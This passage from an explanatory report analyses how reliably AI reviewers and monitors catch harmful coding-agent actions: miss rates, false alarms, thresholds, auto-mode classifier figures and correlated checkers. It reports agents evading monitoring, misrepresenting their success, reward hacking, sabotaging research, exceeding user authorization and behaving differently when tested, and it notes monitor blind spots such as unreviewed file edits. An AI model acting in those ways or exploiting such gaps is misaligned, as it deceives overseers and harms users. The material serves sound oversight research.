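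Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which Rao and colleagues mention as a reason to suspect that models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that detects signs of a test may behave unusually well or misbehave in an unnatural way, so a transcript from a staged test may not represent real use well. The reviewer is also a model, and if it examines staged-looking cases more carefully than ordinary ones, its measured miss rate will be too low. One precaution is to make test cases by changing real transcripts as little as possible.

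Engineers who adjust a reviewer until it passes a set of cases have learned only that it passes those cases. The final measurement needs cases that nobody used for tuning.

### What a sample can show

The company now runs both sets through the reviewer and calculates the miss rate from the harmful cases and the false alarm rate from the harmless ones. It should report each rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

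A reviewer that catches all *n* harmful test cases may still have a true miss rate *p* above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of catching them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

So 100 harmful cases with no misses show only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 harmful cases with no misses. Its agents take 300 days to produce that many, and people would have to find every one. If the reviewer misses one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

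| Harmful test cases | Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% range for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.01% |

The first row is the higher of the two miss rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode. At 100 harmful actions a day, that measurement is consistent with 9 to 30 misses a day. Comparing reviewers also requires large samples. To reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 5% one, a company needs roughly 430 harmful test cases per reviewer, with separate cases for each.

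The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate precisely. Anthropic's rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions corresponds to about 40 false alarms, which gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If someone writes 30 attacks and has a model produce 1,000 variants of each, the set has 30,000 cases, but a reviewer that misses one attack will probably miss most of its variants. The set may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the upper bound is about 10%, not 0.01%.

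### Very low error rates

Aviation and nuclear engineers have faced much stricter requirements than a 10% miss rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would have to run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would have to run for 114 years before one of them failed.

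Testing software and fixing the faults found can take far too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experimental data on six programs and estimated that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The returns diminish because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it didn't. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

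This argument applies only partly to an AI reviewer. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. A company can likewise replay thousands of stored transcripts through a reviewer at once, so machine time rarely limits testing.

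But the company still has to know the right answer to each case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the "test oracle", the means of deciding if each output is right, was completely trustworthy. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to collect, and that their earlier paper had not set a fixed numerical limit, though it was commonly read that way.

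Gathering that evidence might be feasible in the running example, where one miss in 1,000 causes a permanent loss. Keeping such losses to one a century on average requires a miss rate of about 1 in 3,650. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that rate takes about 11,000 harmful cases with no misses, which a large company could produce. But if even one in 1,000 of those cases is a harmless one mislabeled as harmful, the set contains 11 cases that a good reviewer would let through, and each would look like a miss until somebody examined it again. Synthetic cases also don't measure how often the reviewer misses a kind of attack that their makers didn't think of.

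### Checking the cases that the reviewer cleared

A synthetic test set can leave out whole kinds of harm, so the company should also look for misses in real traffic. It can do this by having people label a random sample of the actions the reviewer let through.

When harmful actions are rare, this takes a lot of labeling. On an ordinary day the reviewer in the example clears about 995,900 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 cleared actions has about a 1% chance of including any of those 10. If the labelers found nothing, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% of cleared actions, or about 3,000 misses a day, which is 300 times the true number. They would have to label roughly 300,000 cleared actions to find three misses on average.

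Many reviewers produce a suspicion score as well as a verdict, so the company can find misses faster by concentrating on cleared actions with high scores. Suppose 5 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 most suspicious cleared actions. Labelers would then find one miss in every 2,000 actions they check in that group, instead of one in every 100,000 across all cleared actions. They can correct for this uneven sampling by weighting each result according to how likely they were to pick that action.

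Some of the sample should still be random, because high scores identify only the cases the reviewer came close to flagging, and the worst misses may have received very low scores. Complaints, incident reports and audits of damaged systems can reveal some of these misses, since they don't depend on the reviewer's scores.

### Correcting the reviewer's own count

A company also needs to know how many harmful actions its agents take, since the same miss rate can mean ten misses a day or a thousand. Often the only figure available is the share of actions that the reviewer flagged. This is usually a wrong estimate of the share that are harmful, because it leaves out the misses and includes the false alarms, but a company that knows the reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate can correct it.

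The correction uses sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). The observed rate of flags is the true rate × sensitivity, plus (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer flags 8% of cases, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of harmful cases is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, which is less than half the flagged rate. As a check, 1,000 cases would include about 35 harmful ones and 965 harmless ones. The reviewer would flag about 32 of the harmful cases and 48 of the harmless ones, for a total of 80, or 8%.

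*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, to models that grade other models' answers. Raw counts overstate a rare property and understate a common one. With the error rates in the example, the reviewer reports too many harmful cases when fewer than a third are harmful, and too few when more than a third are. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the raw grades gave biased win rates for all six chatbots, and the correction brought the bias close to zero.

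The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. If the 90% and 95% above came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, their large-sample formula gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 8%.

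Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the cases are harmless. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 178 of the 200 to harmless cases and only 22 to harmful ones, which reduces the margin to about 3.7 points. This allocation is sensible for estimating how common harm is, but poor for measuring the miss rate, which depends entirely on the harmful cases.

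The correction is unreliable when harm is as rare as in the running example. The reviewer flags 0.409% of all actions, and with a false alarm rate of 0.4% the formula correctly returns 100 harmful actions a day. If the company measured 0.4% but the real rate is 0.41%, the formula would give about 212. If the real rate is 0.39%, it would give a negative number. Anthropic's sample of 10,000 actions leaves an uncertainty of about a tenth of a percentage point, ten times the error in this example. The company would do better to have people check the alarms and count the real ones.

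The correction also assumes that the reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates on the labeled cases as on the real ones. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if harmful cases are more common in one group than in the other. It fails if the real harmful cases are harder to recognize than the labeled ones, which is a serious worry when the labeled cases are synthetic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a checklist for publishing such estimates, which calls for stating whether the figure is corrected, giving the reviewer's error rates with confidence intervals, and justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models. The last item matters because a reviewer that recognizes 90% of one agent's harmful actions may recognize far fewer of another's.

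#### How much labeling a model can save

One way to reduce human labeling is to have a model label most cases and use people only to correct its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the model that judges is right no more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judgments the model supplies. This holds when people label cases chosen uniformly at random.

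The model's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between those verdicts and the true answers. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² can't exceed one half under that condition. In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the largest possible reduction stayed below half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

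The running example meets the condition, because the agents act harmlessly 99.99% of the time and the reviewer is right 99.6% of the time. ρ² is only about 0.02, so using the reviewer's verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed to estimate prevalence from a random sample by about 2%. So many of the reviewer's alarms are false that an alarm is a poor indicator of whether an action is harmful. High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a larger reduction. A model that labeled every action harmless would agree with people 99.99% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed at all.

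One way around the limit is for people to label all 4,090 alarms in a day instead of a random sample. This identifies the 90 catches directly, though the 10 misses are still unaccounted for. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging a task is much easier than doing it. Checking whether a command deleted a database is probably easier than the programming job that led to it. Lee and colleagues found that the outcome varies by task. On the chatbot votes, none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough to improve on a direct evaluation using the same human labels, but on another benchmark a small model was.

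### Following an alarm through the whole pipeline

A reviewer's miss rate describes one stage of a longer process. Suppose the company also runs a transcript reader that sees 95% of agent activity and flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it sees. An automatic filter then removes likely false alarms but keeps 90% of the correct flags, and human reviewers recognize 80% of the harmful transcripts that reach them. The company acts on 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 62%, of harmful transcripts. The whole process therefore misses about 38%, almost four times the transcript reader's own miss rate of 10%.

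Published figures rarely cover the whole review process. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. To measure this, a company has to insert test transcripts at the start of the process and count how many reach a person.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks, and that no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that they hadn't.

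GovAI points out that the last result is weak evidence of a low miss rate if employees notice only the obvious cases. A monitor could catch all of those and still miss every subtle one. The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, that would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, even if those cases were typical. The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean either that nothing serious happened or that the monitor failed to recognize something serious.

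Besides the monitored share and the detection lag, GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that the reviewers pass on for a response. An outsider could use these figures to do the multiplication above for a real company. GovAI also wants companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is the hardest recommendation to satisfy because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks to compare them with. AISI calls this an unsolved problem.

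None of these measurements stays valid indefinitely. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, judging by its pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Rao and colleagues argue that tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that developers need to keep measuring afterwards to detect drift and unforeseen outputs. Their report for NIST divides such monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. A reviewer's error rates fall mainly under the first category, and attempts to evade the reviewer under the fourth. The experts Rao and colleagues consulted had not settled how often to measure or how much of the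 work to automate.

A new version of the reviewer, a change to its instructions or a new model behind the agents can each change the miss rate, so each is a reason to measure it again. After a change to the reviewer, the company can rerun its stored cases, which takes little work. After a change to the agents, it needs new harmful cases, because the old transcripts show only how the previous agents misbehaved.

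## Setting the alarm threshold when harmful cases are rare

A reviewer gives each case a suspicion score and flags any case that scores above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. A reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate therefore apply only to the threshold at which they were measured, and the company can choose a different one. The best threshold depends on how rare harmful cases are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how many alarms people have time to check.

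### How many of the alarms are real

Precision depends on the prevalence π, the miss rate *r* and the false alarm rate *f*. A share π(1 − *r*) of all cases are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* are harmless and flagged. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives

precision = π(1 − *r*) / (π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)*f*)

In the running example this is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0039996), or 2.2%, which matches the 90 real alarms among about 4,090.

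Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. At the same false alarm rate, 100 of the reviewer's 4,100 alarms would be real, or 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real with a 10% miss rate, the reviewer could raise only 90 false alarms a day on 999,900 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of 0.009%. That is about 44 times lower than the 0.4% in the example.

Engineers who build intrusion detection software have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its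 alarms are still real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations center that are worse than his example. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them, roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts. The largest group, 49%, correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

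The formula is easier to use with odds. In the running example, the odds that a random action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by (1 − *r*)/*f*, which is 0.9/0.004 = 225, and so raises them to about 1 to 44. This multiplier, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures how informative an alarm is. With the same likelihood ratio, other prevalences give:

| Prevalence | Precision |
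|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

Test sets often resemble the top row. A prevalence of 1 in 50 is also realistic if the company counts whole sessions instead of actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Around 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success.

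### Audits of whole transcripts

Suppose the company's million actions come from 5,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and every harmful action falls in a different session. Then 2% of sessions are harmful, although only 0.01% of actions are. Judging the actions one at a time and adding up the alarms loses the benefit of this higher rate. With a 0.4% false alarm rate per action, about 55% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. To keep the benefit, the reviewer has to judge each session as a whole, and its error rates on that task are much higher than 0.4%.

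The evaluation organization METR (2025) tested AI monitors on transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Some of the agents had engaged in *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. The best monitor for detecting reward hacking had an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. METR also compared the monitors at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%. In the company's 5,000 sessions, that rate would produce 245 false alarms a day. There would be at most 100 real alarms, so up to 29% of all alarms would be real. If only 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.2% of alarms would be real, even with a monitor that caught every harmful session. A monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because the AUROC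 averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use when harm is rare.

Subtle harm is harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one expert carry out ten AI safety research projects honestly and then repeat them with deliberate sabotage. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five human auditors, who could use AI agents and rerun experiments, spent 90 minutes on each record and estimated the probability that it was sabotaged. Over 104 audits, their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

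If a stated probability of 54% counts as a flag, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the honest work. With a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and flagged 73%. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if 1% of real projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits flagged at a 50% threshold would involve sabotage, even though each audit takes an hour and a half of expert work. Lowering the threshold to 30% would reduce that share to about 1.1%.

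These figures are for people with AI assistance. Two leading models audited the same records alone, without running experiments, and had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74. They scored higher than the human auditors, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance. One person, who already knew the honest results, created all the sabotage, so an AI saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

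### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A precision of 2.2% sounds terrible, but it may still be worth paying for. Let *C*f be the cost of a needless review and *C*m the loss from a miss. If an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it wastes (1 − *p*)*C*f on average, and letting it through loses *pC*m. Flagging is the cheaper choice when *pC*m is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*f, which means when

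*p* > *C*f / (*C*f + *C*m)

Suppose a needless review costs a company $5 and a missed harmful action costs it $50,000. The company should then have a person review any action whose probability of being harmful is above 5/50,005, or about 0.01%. Even an action that is 99.98% likely to be harmless should be reviewed, because its 0.02% chance of harm is above that threshold.

By this rule, the reviewer in the running example raises too few alarms. Its 4,000 false alarms cost $20,000 a day, while its 10 misses cost $500,000. Suppose, as before, that 5 of those misses are among the 10,000 most suspicious actions it clears. Those actions have an average 0.05% chance of being harmful, five times the threshold. Flagging them all would cost about $50,000 a day and save $250,000. Precision would fall to 0.7%, but the company would still be better off. The company should not flag the remaining actions,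 because that would cost $4.9 million a day to save another $250,000.

The calculation assumes that the person who checks an alarm always recognizes real harm. If human reviewers recognize only 80% of it, *C*m in the formula falls to $40,000 and the threshold rises to 0.0125%.

The stakes of the action matter far more. The threshold is 9% for an action that could destroy $50 of work and 0.0001% for one that could lose $5 million. A single threshold for all actions therefore directs too much attention to cheap mistakes and too little to expensive ones.

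A serious investigation costs much more than $5 per review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents, which left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the material, or about $300 per transcript. At $300 a review and $50,000 a miss, the threshold would be 0.6%.

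### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if the reviewer's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning about 1 in 10,000 of the actions it scores at 0.01% are harmful. A reviewer that answers in whole percentages can't give a score of 0.01%.

Scores from different models also aren't directly comparable. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, asked six models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a transcript showed reward hacking. With a threshold of 50 for every model, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which generally gave higher scores. A company that switched from Gemini to GPT-5 Nano and kept its threshold would get about 16 times as many false alarms. Changing the threshold would fix only part of the problem, because GPT-5 Nano was also worse at ranking transcripts with reward hacking above those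 without it (an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.96 for Gemini).

Even perfectly calibrated scores become wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a reviewer on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, and it then gives a real action a score of 99%. On the test set, that score meant odds of 99 to 1 that the action was harmful. In the running example, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, and the true probability is about 1%. Axelsson gives a medical example of the same effect. If a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

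The company can make this correction if it knows the prevalence. In the $5 and $50,000 example, the threshold of 0.01% becomes a score of about 50% on the test set's scale. The auditors' answers in the sabotage study need the same correction, because Shenoy and colleagues told them that half the records were sabotaged. At a prevalence of 1%, a calibrated answer of 54% would become about 1.2%.

A more direct check is to sort real actions into bands by score, have people label a sample from each band, and use the share they find harmful as the probability. This works well for high scores. But a band where about 0.01% of actions are harmful needs tens of thousands of labels, so in practice the company will know its probabilities least well around the threshold that the cost rule recommends.

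### When people can't check every alarm

The company often has too few human reviewers to use that threshold. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the 4,090 daily alarms in the example require about 43 people working eight hours each. The 14,090 daily alarms under the cost rule require about 147.

A company with ten human reviewers can check 960 alarms a day, and that capacity sets the threshold. If the stakes are equal, its best option is to check the 960 most suspicious actions, which requires a good ranking but not calibrated probabilities. If those 960 include 60 of the 100 harmful actions, the effective miss rate is 40%, regardless of how well the AI reviewer did in tests. If people instead picked 960 of the 4,090 alarms at random, they would find about 21 harmful actions.

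Axelsson expected low precision to reduce the useful number of alarms further, because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms. In his example, 100 false alarms and two real intrusions a day give a precision of about 2%, and he thought nobody would care about an alarm at that point. The reviewer in the running example also has a precision of about 2%.

### The two stages of auto mode

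Claude Code's auto mode uses two stages to reduce false alarms. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage examines the same input again, reasons about it, and gives the final verdict. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic cases |
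|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With only 52 cases, the margin of error is wide. The 6.6% miss rate is presumably an average over repeated runs, since no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that figure. The synthetic cases are attempts to send sensitive data outside the company, many of them disguised.

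The reasoning stage had to add misses unless it judged every flagged harmful action correctly. It reviews only what the filter flagged, so it can wrongly clear a harmful action but can't catch one that the filter let through. If the filter misses a share *r*₁ of harmful actions and the reasoning stage wrongly clears a share *c* of the rest, the total miss rate is *r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*, which can't be below *r*₁. Anthropic's figures imply that *c* is about 11% for the overeager actions. The reasoning stage's judgment is good, since it also clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it still raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

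On the company's million daily actions, the filter alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms and miss 7 harmful actions. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce the false alarms to 4,000 but raise the misses to 17. If a person reviewed every alarm at $5 each, the reasoning stage would save about $405,000 a day in reviews but lose about $520,000 through the 10 extra misses. At those prices the company would be better off using the filter alone, provided it could find nearly 900 people to check the alarms.

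In auto mode, a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry, but a session stops and returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With the filter alone, the false alarm rate is 8.5%, so an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions on average. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. To work alone for hours, an agent needs a false alarm rate close to 0.4%.

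In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced overwrite that the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

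Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. It reported in August 2026 that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from the March test sets, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the 17% from those sets.

### A stress test with 81% misses

An independent test of auto mode in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher miss rate. The test used 128 requests for routine tasks: deleting old branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. Each request left something unclear, such as which items the user meant, and a fixed rule determined which ones the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorized.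 Auto mode let through 115 of the unauthorized actions, or 81%.

Part of the difference from 17% arises because the classifier doesn't review file edits inside a project, which made up 51 of the unauthorized actions. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects instead. Ji and colleagues saw no sign that this was deliberate evasion. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%).

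Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidental oversteps in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as similarly named branches belonging to different people. They say their rates aren't directly comparable with the 17% and shouldn't be used to estimate performance on ordinary work.

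The precision in this test was 55% (27 real alarms out of 49), 25 times as high as in the running example. But 57% of the reviewed actions were unauthorized, so an alarm did not make it more likely that a given action was one of them. The likelihood ratio was about 0.9, compared with about 200 on Anthropic's own data. Changing the threshold can do little for such a reviewer, because the reviewer will mostly flag more of both authorized and unauthorized actions, or fewer of both. Similarly, when the requests concerned production systems, misses over all actions fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

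A follow-up by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, suggests why the classifier couldn't tell the actions apart. They ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%), Alibaba's Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%) and OpenAI's Codex 78 of 84 (93%). Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that it could delete only the user's own files. Much of the 81% is therefore Bayes error, which no reviewer can avoid on the same input.

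Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Adding a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch worked much better. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. (The 67% is higher than the original 54% because the classifier gave different answers when it judged the same 24 actions again.) The other two products also improved on both rates, although each still had a miss rate of at least 20%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none of them attempted an unauthorized action in 384 runs.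 However, Yang and colleagues tested only complete and correct sentences, taken from the benchmark's answer key, and not the partial or mistaken ones that a busy user might write.

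## What a second checker adds, and how shared errors limit it

Lowering one reviewer's threshold for flagging an action reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To improve this tradeoff, a company can have a second checker review the same actions. How much this helps depends on how the company combines the verdicts and how often the checkers are wrong about the same cases.

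### Three ways to combine verdicts

If one checker's flag is enough to flag an action, a harmful action gets through only if every checker misses it. Requiring all the checkers to flag an action removes most false alarms, but a single miss then lets a harmful action through. Majority voting falls between the two.

Suppose the company adds checkers with the same error rates as its reviewer, a 10% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, and that their errors are *independent*, so a mistake by one checker doesn't change the chance that another makes one. The chance that several checkers are all wrong is the product of their error rates, so two checkers both miss a harmful action 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

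| Rule, with independent errors | Misses a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 4,000 |
| Two checkers, flag if either flags | 1 | 8,000 |
| Two checkers, flag only if both flag | 19 | 16 |
| Three checkers, flag if any flags | 0.1 | 12,000 |
| Three checkers, majority vote | 2.8 | 48 |

The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. At the earlier prices of $5 for a needless review and $50,000 for a miss, one reviewer's mistakes cost the company $520,000 a day. Acting on a flag from either of two checkers would reduce that to about $90,000, while requiring both to flag would raise it to $950,000. The majority vote would cost about $140,000 but produce only about 145 alarms a day, which two people could check.

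The rules also differ in how much the second checker has to read. If both checkers must flag an action, the second only has to read the 4,090 actions that the first flagged. The two stages of auto mode work this way. If either flag is enough, the second checker has to read the 995,910 actions that the first cleared.

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting in 1785. As Kohli (2026) states it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, a majority of five misses 0.9 a day and a majority of nine misses one every 11 days. But if each voter is worse than chance, the majority becomes less accurate as the panel grows. If independent reviewers each miss some kind of action 60% of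 the time, a majority of nine misses it 73% of the time.

### When two checkers miss the same cases

Real checkers' errors are seldom independent. The *error correlation*, *r*, measures how much more often two checkers err on the same cases than chance would produce, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If the checkers' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of harmful cases that both let through is

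joint miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that accept the same false claim. To derive it, we score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two checkers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance of the scores. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

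For two checkers that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With *r* = 0.39, roughly the average Kohli measured across nine models, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 ≈ 4.5%. The pair therefore misses about 4.5 harmful actions a day, compared with 1 if their errors were independent.

The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because the pair can't share more misses than the better checker makes. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Their joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the weaker checker adds nothing, because it misses everything the better one misses. The correlation between their errors is still only 0.69, because two checkers with different error rates can't have identical errors. A correlation that suggests partial overlap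 can therefore mean that the second checker is useless.

Correlation between the checkers' errors matters more as the checkers get better. If both have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, the second checker misses a share *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of what the first one missed. With *r* = 0.39, that share is 45% when *p* is 10% and 40% when *p* is 1%. It never falls below 39%, so the second checker can't catch more than 61% of the first one's misses. If their errors were independent, it would catch 99% of those misses when *p* is 1%.

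The same formula applies to false alarms. If the correlation there is also 0.39, requiring both checkers to flag an action leaves about 1,570 false alarms a day, compared with 16 if their errors were independent. Flagging an action when either checker does produces about 6,400 false alarms instead of 8,000, but this small saving doesn't make up for the extra misses. Mistakes under that rule cost about $258,000 a day, compared with $90,000 if errors were independent. Lowering the first reviewer's threshold to flag 10,000 more actions, as in the earlier example, would bring the cost to about $320,000. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of a correlated second checker by lowering the threshold instead, and should compare the two options before paying to run another model on a million actions a day.

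To measure the correlation, the company has to run both checkers on the same harmful cases and count the joint misses. On 1,000 cases, it should find about 10 if the errors are independent and about 45 if *r* is 0.39, which are easy to tell apart. On 100 cases, the expected counts are about 1 and about 4.5, which are hard to tell apart. For extremely reliable systems, joint failures are too rare to count, so the test becomes impractical. This is one reason Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, rejected independence as an assumption for such systems.

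### Programs written separately that failed together

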